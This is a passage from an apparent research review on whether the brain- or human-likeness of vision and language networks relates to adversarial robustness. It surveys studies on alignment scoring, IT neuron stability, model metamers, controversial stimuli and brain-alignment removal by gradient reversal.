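Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested an assumption made in surveys and scaling studies, that a network with a higher likeness score is more like a brain or a person. In simulations, they used one vision network to generate odd-one-out choices, so they knew which network should score highest. They then scored 20 networks against those choices in the usual way. Even with 4.2 million choices to fit, the network that generated them scored highest less than 80% of the time.

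### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows exactly how people represent pictures, so there is no direct way to check whether the best-scoring network represents them most like people do. Model recovery instead tests the scoring procedure on data generated by a network rather than a person. If the procedure works, the network that generated the data should score highest.

Avitan and Golan started with 20 trained networks of varied designs. They fitted each one to 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS, using a linear map *W*:

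$$S = (XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

*X* holds the activations of the network's last layer for the 1,854 pictures, and each entry of *S* is the similarity between two pictures. These similarities set the probabilities of the network's choices, as in AligNet.

People often disagree, so the test would be too easy if the networks' choices had no randomness. In a set of 1,000 triplets that 30 people judged, one person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time. The researchers adjusted the randomness of each network's choices until they were as hard to predict as people's.

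For each simulation, they generated choices from one fitted network, the source. They then fitted a new *W* to these choices for each of the 20 networks in its original state, including the source, and tested the predictions on pictures left out of the fitting. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 amounts of data, using each network as the source 30 times at each amount. The source has an advantage because some *W* is certain to reproduce its choices as well as the randomness allows.

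With a few thousand triplets, the procedure identified the source network in fewer than 20% of simulations, compared with 5% for picking a network at random. With 100,000 triplets, which is more typical of a single experiment, it succeeded in less than 50%. Adding ten more networks to the comparison lowered the best result from just under 80% to about 70%.

In the larger set, the top-scoring network shared the source's type of training (labels, pictures alone, or pictures with captions) in 73.7% of simulations and its type of design (convolutional or transformer) in 70.3%. Both figures are close to the rate of exact identification, so when the top-scoring network was not the source, it usually differed from the source in properties that researchers want to learn about. The errors were also systematic, as one network, a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, often scored highest on data from other networks.

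The test is strict because a source that comes a close second counts as a failure. On their own data, 16 of the original 20 networks had an average rank of second or better, so the scores are informative. But real studies are harder in one respect, because the true source of the data, human vision, is never among the candidates.

### Why a flexible map hides differences

Suppose two networks each have one unit for whether something is an animal and one for whether it is green. A lizard scores +1 on both, a dog +1 and −1, and a cucumber −1 and +1. Network A doubles the animal unit and network B doubles the green unit. Multiplying the activations and adding them up gives these similarities:

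| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network B after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Lizard and cucumber | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Dog and cucumber | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Network A groups the lizard with the dog, as people do, while network B groups it with the cucumber. A map that doubles B's animal unit and halves its green unit makes B's activations identical to A's, so the two networks get the same likeness score once the map is applied. But B's own classifier still receives the original activations, in which color counts for more than being an animal.

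A full *W* can also mix units together. For a network with 2,048 units in its last layer, *W* has about 4.2 million weights. With no limit on those weights, the network could usually reproduce any table of similarities for the pictures in the fitting set. Testing on new pictures and adding a penalty that keeps *W* close to a simple rescaling both reduce this freedom, but neither removes it. Differences in the number of units do not explain the errors, because reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not help.

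Avitan and Golan found that the procedure had the most trouble identifying networks whose similarities had changed a lot when fitted to human judgments. A likely reason is that these networks need the same large change again to reproduce their own artificial choices, and the penalty discourages large changes. Networks that were more human-like to begin with need less adjustment. Networks whose fitted activations varied in many independent directions were also harder to identify.

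Restricting the map made the source easier to identify but made predictions less accurate. The researchers compared no map, a map that only rescales units, a map to ten dimensions and a full map. The full map predicted human choices best, but with it several networks came close to the noise ceiling and none stood out.

These simulations involved only behavior, and Avitan and Golan caution that the problem could be more or less severe with neural data. Brain studies show a similar lack of separation between models. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* reports that all the designs it tested matched human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. If fitted scores bunch together like this, that may also contribute to the plateau in the scaling studies. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*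 found that units selective for a category, such as faces, do not behave like brain regions with the same preference. Those units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the regions' responses, so a network can predict a region well without containing units like its neurons.

### Equal scores from different errors

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, explain mathematically how networks can predict a brain area equally well in different ways. They split a network's activations into independent patterns of variation across pictures. After fitting a linear map on *p* pictures, the prediction error is approximately

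$$E(p) = \sum_i a_i E_i(p), \qquad E_i(p) \propto \frac{1}{(p\lambda_i+\kappa)^2}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the share of the neurons' variation that follows pattern *i*, *λ*ᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the network, and *κ* depends on the amount of data and the other patterns. The map can be fitted to a strong pattern with few pictures, but a weak one takes many, so predictions are good if the neurons vary mainly along the network's strong patterns. The ranking of networks can also change with the number of pictures, because weak patterns improve predictions only when there is enough data.

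The researchers summarize the separate errors by their overall size *R* and by the number of patterns *D* across which they are spread, with

$$E = R\sqrt{D}$$

A network with an error of 0.4 spread evenly over four patterns has *R* = 0.2 and *D* = 4. A network with the same error spread evenly over a hundred patterns has *R* = 0.04 and *D* = 100. Both would get the same benchmark score, although the first makes a few large errors and the second makes many small ones.

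Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 layers from 32 networks, and its predictions closely matched the measured errors, especially in V4 and IT. Networks with similar scores differed in *R* and *D*, but less than the researchers had expected. In V2, V4 and IT, an adversarially trained ResNet50 predicted neural responses about as well as an ordinary one, but its errors were concentrated in fewer patterns. So two networks can get similar scores on these benchmarks even when they differ greatly in robustness and in how they match the brain.

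### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) predicted network units from neurons in macaque IT to look for the features that a fitted map can ignore. Networks that explained about half of the variation in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between two monkeys worked about equally well in both directions.

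*Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), York University's announcement of the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, says the researchers used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and chairs, and another 300 showing the same objects as outlines, drawings and other renditions. The parts of the networks that matched the brain also predicted human behavior better. Kar concludes that networks solve visual tasks partly with internal strategies that the brain may not use.

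When recorded neurons fail to predict a network unit, the brain may still have the feature that unit represents. The feature might exist in another brain area, or the electrodes may have missed it because they reach only a small sample of neurons. However, the comparison between monkeys had the same sampling limitation and showed no such asymmetry. The unmatched units matter for robustness mainly if the network's classifier depends on them.

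A high reverse score can also mislead. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on unlabeled pictures, without brain data, using a penalty that concentrated its activations in fewer patterns. The share of its units' variation that IT neurons could explain rose from 12% to 29%, but the network became worse at predicting the neurons. The researchers call this loss modest, though their combined scores for the two directions imply a fall from roughly half or more to about a third. A network with fewer patterns may be easier to predict because it contains less to predict, so researchers need to report both directions.

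### Backgrounds and textures

Networks and brains may also match because they respond similarly to something other than the object in a picture. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) reanalyzed IT recordings that Brain-Score uses and found that a good proportion of the networks' ability to predict neural responses came from the pictures' backgrounds.

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that networks match human visual processing because both represent texture-like features, not the overall form of objects. This could help explain why networks that are better at recognizing objects are not reliably better at predicting neurons' responses.

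Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea earlier in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They recorded EEG from 57 people viewing 200 photographs, versions that kept the textures but had no recognizable objects, and versions with only the object. They then used the activations of five network designs to predict the responses to the original photographs. Activations for the texture versions predicted these responses almost as well as activations for the photographs themselves.

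The result is striking, but the researchers made the texture versions with VGG-19, a network of the same general kind as those they tested, so the pictures may preserve the statistics that such networks compute. EEG is also too coarse to rule out a finer brain response to form. Networks have more than texture in common, since *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined over 200,000 dimensions in varied networks and found that the shared ones included properties related to meaning.

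If texture accounts for most of a score, two networks could score equally well on brain-likeness even if only one recognizes shapes reliably. Such a score might still be related to robustness, since a texture benchmark for V2 was one of the better predictors of it in the survey by Hoak and colleagues.

### Disagreement between measures

How human-like a model appears also depends on the measure. Ahlert and colleagues found that models' agreement with people on the odd-one-out task correlated more strongly with V1 scores than with other behavioral measures or IT scores. Agreement with people about which parts of a picture matter did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

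The overall Brain-Score ranking also depended mostly on behavior. Behavioral scores explained 95% of the variation in the overall score, and neural scores only 33%. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The top two networks overall ranked 71st and 75th on neural scores. When Ahlert and colleagues averaged each network's ranks instead of its scores, the new ranking correlated at only 0.47 with the old one.

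Ahlert and colleagues suggest that likeness has several separate dimensions, if the measures are sound. The model-recovery results give some reason to doubt that all of the measures are. Either way, a network's overall rank is little help in telling which aspects of vision it shares with people.

### What a weak correlation with robustness can mean

Errors in a likeness score weaken its correlation with anything else. If the errors are unrelated to robustness, and robustness itself is measured perfectly, then

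$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in likeness. With *ρ* = 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.33. This is close to the 0.31 that Hoak and colleagues found between neural scores and resistance to the smallest attacks. But nobody knows *ρ* for these scores, and a weak true relationship measured well would give the same result. Averaging many benchmarks, as Hoak and colleagues did, reduces independent errors but not a flaw that the benchmarks share, such as an overly flexible map.

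In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested whether fitting a network to the brain filters out its fragile features. They fitted 14 networks to human scans of regions that respond to faces, bodies or scenes, and the networks predicted responses to new pictures about equally well. The researchers then searched for the tiny changes to the pictures that would most alter the predicted brain response.

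Input changes too small for people to notice could push a predicted brain response far outside its expected range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little effect. The fitted map had therefore kept fragile features. The networks differed much more in this sensitivity than in how well they predicted brain responses, and adversarially trained versions were considerably more stable.

Problems with the score affect surveys more than experiments that change a network. Shao and colleagues trained networks on brain scans and could compare their robustness directly with that of control networks, without a likeness score. But their method required only that a linear output reproduce the brain response, so the networks could have kept features with no counterpart in the brain. That might limit how much such training can improve robustness.

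### A measure that could count against the hypothesis

A serious objection to blaming the score is that if every weak correlation can be put down to poor measurement, no survey could count against the hypothesis that likeness makes models more robust. Positive correlations based on the same scores would also be suspect. Whatever its cause, a weak correlation makes existing likeness scores a poor guide for an engineer choosing robust networks. Blaming the score can defend only the claim that real likeness brings robustness, and that claim remains untested until someone builds a better measure.

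A better measure would have to identify the source network in simulations with realistic noise, and should give two brains of the same species a high score. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) uses comparisons between animals to decide what kind of map to allow between a network and a brain. It reports that a measure can both predict responses well and identify the correct mechanism, so the trade-off Avitan and Golan found may not apply to every kind of map.

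Other researchers have made the test more demanding. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) lets the map use only a few of a network's units. In V2, this showed that networks differ mainly in how much their few most predictive units contribute. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) compares the reproducible parts of a person's brain response that a network recovers with those that other people's brains recover. Decision variable correlation compares networks and brains by their decisions on individual pictures.

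The choice of pictures also matters, and Avitan and Golan recommend pictures on which the networks make different predictions. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. The two predicted a monkey's IT responses almost equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter pictures so that, according to its predictions, they would raise or lower a neuron's activity by set amounts. When the same monkey saw the altered pictures, the two networks differed dramatically in how well their pictures controlled the neurons.

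But tests with altered pictures can become circular. McNeal and Ratan Murty favor adversarially trained networks partly because these networks' predictions change little when pictures are altered slightly. A likeness score that rewarded this stability would correlate with robustness by design. To avoid this, researchers would have to record how the brain responds to the same altered pictures and score networks on whether they predict those responses, including any changes caused by the alterations. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not make such recordings.

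Researchers would also need to choose the measure before looking at robustness. If real likeness makes networks robust, likeness scores should correlate more strongly with robustness as measures get better at identifying the source network in simulations. If a measure identifies the source reliably but its scores still correlate only weakly with robustness, poor measurement is not a good explanation for the weak correlation.

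## Networks trained to resist attacks, compared with brains and people

If human-like vision makes networks robust, making networks robust might also make them more human-like. Researchers can test this with adversarial training, which raises robustness without using data from brains or people. Robust networks share some sensitivities with people and monkeys that ordinary networks lack. But Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that these networks still sort many unusual images differently from people.

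### How stable neurons in IT are

The argument for copying the brain usually assumes that neurons are much harder to disturb than network units. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested this by attacking recording sites in a monkey's IT. They defined a site's sensitivity as

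$$s(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \big| r(x) - r(x+\delta) \big|\Big]$$

Here *r*(*x*) is the site's response to picture *x*, *σ* is how much its responses vary across ordinary pictures, and *E*ₓ is the average over pictures. Dividing by *σ* puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

Nobody can compute the gradients that an attack such as PGD would need to target a brain directly. The researchers therefore attacked a model of the brain's responses, an adversarially trained ResNet50 with a linear map to 21 recording sites. Each day for six days, they searched for the small image changes that would most alter each site's predicted response, showed the monkey the original and altered pictures, and retrained the model on the measured responses. At *ε* = 1, the attacks on the last day changed the measured responses 2.7 times as much as those on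 the second day.

A change of that size is tiny. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of ℓ2 size 1.73, and the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 size of up to about 6 on these pictures. Guo and colleagues showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether the pictures were identical. At *ε* = 1, 51% of the answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

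Attacks on an ordinary ResNet50 changed its units' responses by more than ten times their normal variation. Responses at the IT sites changed only about a tenth as much, which fits the usual view that brains are more stable. But responses in two adversarially trained networks changed slightly less than those at the IT sites. The true gap between these two networks and the IT sites may be larger, because the researchers could attack the networks directly but had to attack the neurons through an imperfect model, and a better attack could only make the neurons look more fragile.

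Small changes to a picture could reverse a site's apparent preference for a category. The researchers took pictures from the category that a site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. On average, a change of size 4 raised the response to the level for the site's favorite category. At size 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their favorite categories, although the altered pictures usually did not look like they belonged to those categories.

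This weakens the premise that brain-like units are especially robust. If a network's units behaved exactly like these IT sites, they would be far more stable than the units of an ordinary network, but no more stable than those of an adversarially trained one.

However, perception may stay stable even when individual neurons do not. Each attack targeted one site, whereas recognizing an object draws on many neurons. If an attack strongly shifts one neuron and leaves 99 others unchanged, the average of the hundred changes little. Guo and colleagues suggest that this kind of error correction may happen across the population of neurons or in a later brain area. They also say primate object recognition may be less robust than it seems. Their recordings, which come from one monkey, don't show which explanation is correct.

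### Small changes that alter what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) looked for small image changes that would affect human perception. They used ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet50s to alter pictures from nine animal categories, such as dogs, birds and crabs. People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the nine labels.

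The largest image changes in the main comparisons had an ℓ2 size of 30, while two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random changes up to size 30 do not disturb human recognition. Changes designed using the ordinary network also had very little effect on people. But when the changes were designed using a network trained against attacks of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

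Image changes designed with the robust network could also steer people toward a chosen category. With changes of size 30, people picked the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real picture from that category, within the same size limit, did not have this effect. The method also worked on photographs from the internet (55%) and on pure noise (70%), so it did not depend on ImageNet pictures.

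These changes were fairly large, about five times the ℓ2 size that the usual ℓ∞ limit allows. Guo and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues' argument that anyone with a budget above 20 can change what people see by pasting in a new object. If an altered picture contains features of a bird, "bird" is a reasonable answer from either a person or a network. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that human vision is fragile in the way ordinary networks are, but better evidence that adversarial training makes a network depend on features people also use.

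People were still harder to fool than robust networks. Gaziv and colleagues showed the altered pictures to a second robust network that differed from the first only in its random starting point, and it made the same share of errors as people when the changes were about half as large. Training against larger attacks did not close this gap. Pictures altered using a network trained against attacks of size 10 were less effective at changing people's answers than those altered using the network trained at size 3.

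### Pictures that a network cannot tell apart

Adversarial examples show that a network can react to differences people ignore, but a network can also ignore differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues tested for the second problem in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They used model metamers, which are different inputs that produce almost the same activations at some layer of a network.

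To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a layer's activations for a natural picture, such as one of a dog, then adjusted the pixels of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. Every later layer also responds in nearly the same way, so the network classifies the result as a dog. If the network discards only the information that people discard, people should also see a dog. Participants chose what they saw from 16 categories.

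People could recognize metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks, but those from the last layers mostly looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance. This was also true of networks trained without labels. Training on stylized pictures, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers easier to recognize.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognizable, though still less so than natural pictures. Training on random changes of the same size did not have the same benefit, so exposure to altered pictures cannot be the whole explanation. Speech-recognition networks gave similar results.

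But the amount of robustness did not explain the benefit. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognizability was 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained networks differed from the rest on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One had a simulated V1 at the front, as in a VOneNet. The other smoothed its activations before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. They were about equally robust to attacks, but people recognized metamers from the smoothing network much more easily. Equally robust networks can therefore differ a lot in how human-like they are, and here the explicitly brain-inspired one was less human-like.

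Other networks also failed to recognize most of the metamers that people could not recognize. Each ordinary network seems to ignore differences in its own way, and adversarial training removes some of these idiosyncrasies. Metamers are an incomplete measure of likeness, though. A program that copied its input would pass the test, because its only metamer would be the original picture. Recognizability also did not correlate significantly with Brain-Score's neural benchmarks after correction for multiple tests.

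### Controlling neurons and decoding brain scans

Stronger evidence for a link comes from attempts to control neurons with pictures that a network has altered. Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025) proposed these tests because prediction scores increasingly fail to distinguish between networks. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that, of the two ResNet-50s mentioned earlier, the adversarially trained one controlled the neurons precisely.

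*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), a conference summary, reports similar success with an adversarially trained Vision Transformer. For some recording channels, the correlation with the intended response exceeded 0.8. The robust networks' pictures looked more "shape-like", and those from other networks more "texture-like". In later work that Reznik and colleagues cite, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks gave stronger control than ordinary ones.

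*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarizes further findings from that group. Networks that failed at control tended to add fine detail that had less effect on the neurons. Yet some of these networks could predict which pictures made by other networks would control the neurons. Such a network must contain useful information about the neurons, but using it to search for a better picture leads to changes that affect its own activations and not the brain's. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to these changes, so it could improve control without making the network's response to ordinary pictures more brain-like.

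In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained networks had an advantage with ordinary pictures too. Brain decoding reverses the usual prediction test by estimating a network's activations, often CLIP's, from a person's brain scan. Bok and colleagues kept the decoding method fixed and replaced standard CLIP with four adversarially trained versions.

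The best version raised the share of scans matched to the correct picture by 13% relative to standard CLIP. The researchers also compared the networks' activations directly with the scans, using representational similarity. The table gives the average for four people.

| Version of CLIP | Attack size in training | Representational similarity to scans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.285 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 0.350 |
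| FARE | 4/255 | 0.366 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 0.386 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0.425 |

FARE and TeCoA both start from the original CLIP and train its image network further on attacked pictures. TeCoA guides this training with text labels, while FARE trains the network to keep its activations for attacked pictures close to CLIP's original ones. With either method, training against larger attacks raised the similarity. The robust versions also generally did better on a second set of scans, whose test pictures came from categories absent from the decoder's training data.

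Simpler activations, which could be easier to predict from a scan, would not alone explain the better matching, because the decoder still has to distinguish the correct picture from others. But Bok and colleagues did not include a version of CLIP with the same extra training on unaltered pictures, so it is hard to separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the extra training. The rise with attack size does suggest that the attacks contributed.

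Guo and colleagues also found that adversarial training could improve the match to IT. When choosing their stand-in, they compared layers of ResNet50s trained against attacks of different sizes. One layer matched best on three criteria: representational similarity, prediction with a fitted map, and how well attacks on the network transferred to neurons. That layer came from a network trained against attacks of size 2, which was not the strongest training they tested.

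### No closer match in V4 and IT decisions

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found no such improvement when they compared only the information needed to tell objects apart. To compare how a monkey and a network distinguish cars from planes, for example, they find the direction in the monkey's neural responses that best separates the two categories, then record where each picture falls along it. Pictures near the car end are easy to classify as cars, and those near the middle are hard to classify. They do the same with the network's activations and correlate the two sets of positions within each category. A high correlation means that cars that fall closer to the planes in the monkey's responses also tend to do so in the network's activations.

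They averaged this over all pairs of eight categories and corrected for noise. The data came from 3,200 pictures and about 100 neurons in V4 and IT in each of two monkeys.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinary networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

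In Qian and colleagues' study, adversarial training made networks of different designs more similar to one another but not to the monkeys. The adversarially trained networks' lower accuracy is unlikely to have hidden an improvement, since the less accurate ordinary networks tended to match the monkeys better. The study's main weakness is its small number of neurons and monkeys. In the IT scaling study, adversarial training also failed to remove the trade-off between accuracy and neural predictivity.

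These findings can be compatible with the brain-decoding results. Bok and colleagues compared versions of one network and measured how each version arranged the whole set of pictures. Qian and colleagues compared mostly different designs and considered only what helped separate two categories. Adversarial training might make a network's overall arrangement of pictures more brain-like without changing which cars look most like planes.

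Networks can have similar internal representations and still classify pictures differently. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) found that robust networks trained on ImageNet had more similar representations than standard networks did, but agreed less often about what ordinary pictures showed. Much of the disagreement came from the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the networks' answers more alike. Qian and colleagues fitted their own classifier to every network, so their measure would miss differences that arise in the final layer. Researchers have to test the networks' own answers to find out whether robust networks classify pictures as people do.

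### Images that divide robust networks

Reznik and colleagues compared networks with people using controversial stimuli, which are images designed so that two networks classify them differently. Most networks classify an ordinary photograph of a lion correctly, so such a photograph does little to show which network is more human-like. If one network classifies an image as a lion with high confidence and another classifies it as a race car, a person's answer can match at most one of them.

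Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had earlier made such images from handwritten digits and small photographs. When a robust network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people's judgments tended to match the robust network's, which supports a link between robustness and similarity to people. But when two robust networks gave different answers, people often could not recognize anything in the image, so their judgments were less informative.

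To get images with recognizable objects, Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and a choice of categories. They selected four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two Transformers, and took two at a time. For classifiers *f* and *g* with target categories *A* and *B*, they searched for an image *x* that minimized

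$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

If *f* gives "lion" a probability of 0.9 and *g* gives "race car" a probability of 0.8, the total is about 0.33. It reaches zero only when both networks give their different answers a probability of 1. The search tried 22 candidates at a time, kept adjusting them toward the better ones, and used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere.

The researchers selected 1,008 images from eight categories, including frogs, lions, ships and planes. Sixty people classified the images, with ten judging each one. They chose between the two networks' answers and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

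| Whose answers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A targeted network and a person | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of other people and a person, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| One of 17 untargeted robust networks and a person | 67.3% on average |
| Two people | 81.3% on average |
| Two of the 17 untargeted networks | 67.2% on average |

The way the researchers made the images guarantees part of the contrast in the first two rows. Each person had to choose one of the two targeted networks' answers, so every choice agreed with one network and disagreed with the other. The two networks' average agreement with people must therefore be exactly 50%, however human-like they are.

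None of the four networks was clearly more human-like than its rivals. The split in agreement between any two networks was never more uneven than 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed significantly from an even one. The design could have revealed a clear winner, because in a simulation where one network's preferences determined the human choices, that network's share was between 85.5% and 87.9%.

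That result alone does not show how human-like the four are. Two networks that usually agreed with people could still make rare errors on different images, and the search was designed to find such images. The problem remains even if the analysis is limited to images on which all ten people agreed, or to answers given with certainty, because each answer still had to match one of the two networks' answers.

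Another score also took account of confidence, so a network could score above zero even with 50% agreement if it was more confident when it agreed with people than when it disagreed. Both convolutional networks scored above zero, at 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The two Transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

The 17 untargeted networks give better evidence of a general mismatch. The researchers had not used them to make or select the images, so that process did not push their agreement with people toward 50%. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, well above chance but 14 percentage points below the agreement between two people. The best network reached 73.2%. The networks agreed with each other no more often than with people, so their errors do not come from one shared, non-human way of classifying images.

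This gap probably overstates the difference on everyday pictures, because the search selected images that robust networks disagreed about, and other robust networks may have trouble with the same images. A fairer comparison would also include images chosen because people disagree about them.

Among the 17 networks, accuracy under attack did not significantly predict agreement with people, and neither did size or accuracy on clean pictures. With so few networks, all fairly robust, a modest relationship could easily go undetected. The experiment shows that robust networks differ from people, but Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks on these images, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought the robust ones any closer to people. Earlier work by Golan and colleagues suggests that it might have.

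The mismatch makes sense because adversarial training requires a network to keep the same answer only within a small distance of each training picture, which leaves most possible images unconstrained. A network can do this for every photograph of a lion and still place the boundary between lions and race cars somewhere people would not. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that also learn what pictures of each category look like, since such classifiers predicted people's answers better on small images.

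None of this is evidence against the claim that making a network more human-like or brain-like would make it more robust. Even if all human-like networks were robust, other networks could be robust too.

### Whether robustness requires human-like categories

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that robustness and human-likeness are more closely connected. They think networks are easy to fool because they accept far too many images as examples of each category, and that networks can't become fully robust until this changes.

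The researchers study all the images that a network assigns to a category, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust it until the network is confident that it shows a cat. They then measure in how many independent directions the resulting images vary:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where *λ*ⱼ is the variance in direction *j*. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, *d* is 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, *d* is close to 1.

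A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 brightness values, so *d* can be at most 3,072. It was about 3,060 for an ordinary network and about 10 for natural photographs of a single category. The images the network classifies as cats therefore spread through almost every direction in which an image can vary, and most of them look like noise to people. CLIP gave similar results, even when the researchers replaced the description of the category with a meaningless string of letters.

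A set that spreads in more directions will usually pass closer to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid at a random position. If *D* is the number of brightness values and the ellipsoid is wide enough, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

With *D* = 3,072, a set with 20 dimensions is at a squared distance of about 509, close to the 512 expected between two random images. For sets that extend in nearly all directions, the distance in the simulation fell to about 50. An attacker would then need only a small change to make the network classify a picture of a dog as a cat.

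The theory predicts that more robust networks will have lower-dimensional categories, and the researchers found this across 18 networks. But even in the most robust networks, categories had a dimension of about 250, compared with 10 for natural photographs. For a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional categories, such as dogs and horses, noise turned into images people could recognize. This fits the metamer results, in which adversarial training made images more recognizable but not fully natural.

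The comparison with people is indirect because the researchers used photographs of cats and did not measure which images people would confidently call a cat. People also recognize cats in drawings, in unusual colors and through a good deal of noise. A slight change to any pixel leaves a cat recognizable, so the human category must extend at least a little way in every direction. Its dimension by this formula could therefore be higher than 10, though probably still far below an ordinary network's.

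The method may also partly produce the correlation between dimension and robustness. An easily fooled network becomes confident after a small change to the starting noise, so the sampled images remain almost random and vary in nearly all directions. A robust network requires larger changes, which move the images further from noise. Dimension may therefore be another measure of how easy a network is to fool rather than a separate cause.

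The geometry also does not show that human-like categories are strictly necessary for robustness. Robust accuracy depends only on how a network classifies images close to the test pictures. In principle, a network could classify those correctly and still mistake enormous numbers of distant noise images for cats. The ellipsoid argument makes this seem unlikely, but it places the category at random, which training does not do.

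None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension of its categories, so the evidence is correlational. A direct test would be to train a network, without adversarial attacks, to reject noise and other images that people would not call a cat. If that lowered the dimension and also made the network harder to fool with images close to real photographs, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

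## Language models with brain alignment removed or added

A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, and its activations help predict brain scans of people reading the same text. Researchers can weaken or strengthen this match and see how the model's abilities change. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to stop matching the brain while still predicting words. The models then did worse on many tests of grammar and meaning. But the training may have erased information about language that brains and models both need, so the lower scores may not mean that brain likeness itself helps. Most studies of this kind also measure competence on ordinary text, not robustness.

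### How gradient reversal works

Merlin and Toneva used three fairly small models. BERT fills in missing words, and GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B predict the next word. The fMRI scans came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and from six who read 11 stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a storytelling program.

Each model had two outputs. One predicted words as usual, and the other used the model's activations to predict the responses of voxels in the brain's language regions. The loss is

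$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{words}} + 10\,L_{\text{brain}}, \qquad L_{\text{brain}} = -\operatorname{mean}(r^2)$$

where *r* is the correlation between a voxel's predicted and measured responses. If *r* is 0.3, the voxel contributes −0.09 to *L*_brain.

Ordinary training would lower both parts of the loss and make the model more brain-like. Merlin and Toneva instead put a gradient reversal layer between the model and its brain output. This layer passes activations forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient. The brain output therefore learns to predict the scans as well as it can, while the model's own weights *θ* change to make that harder. With step size *η*, a simplified update is

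$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(0.1\,\nabla L_{\text{words}} - 10\,\nabla L_{\text{brain}}\big)$$

Squaring the correlation makes zero the best result. Without the square, a correlation of −0.3 could count as a success, although the model's activations would still contain the information.

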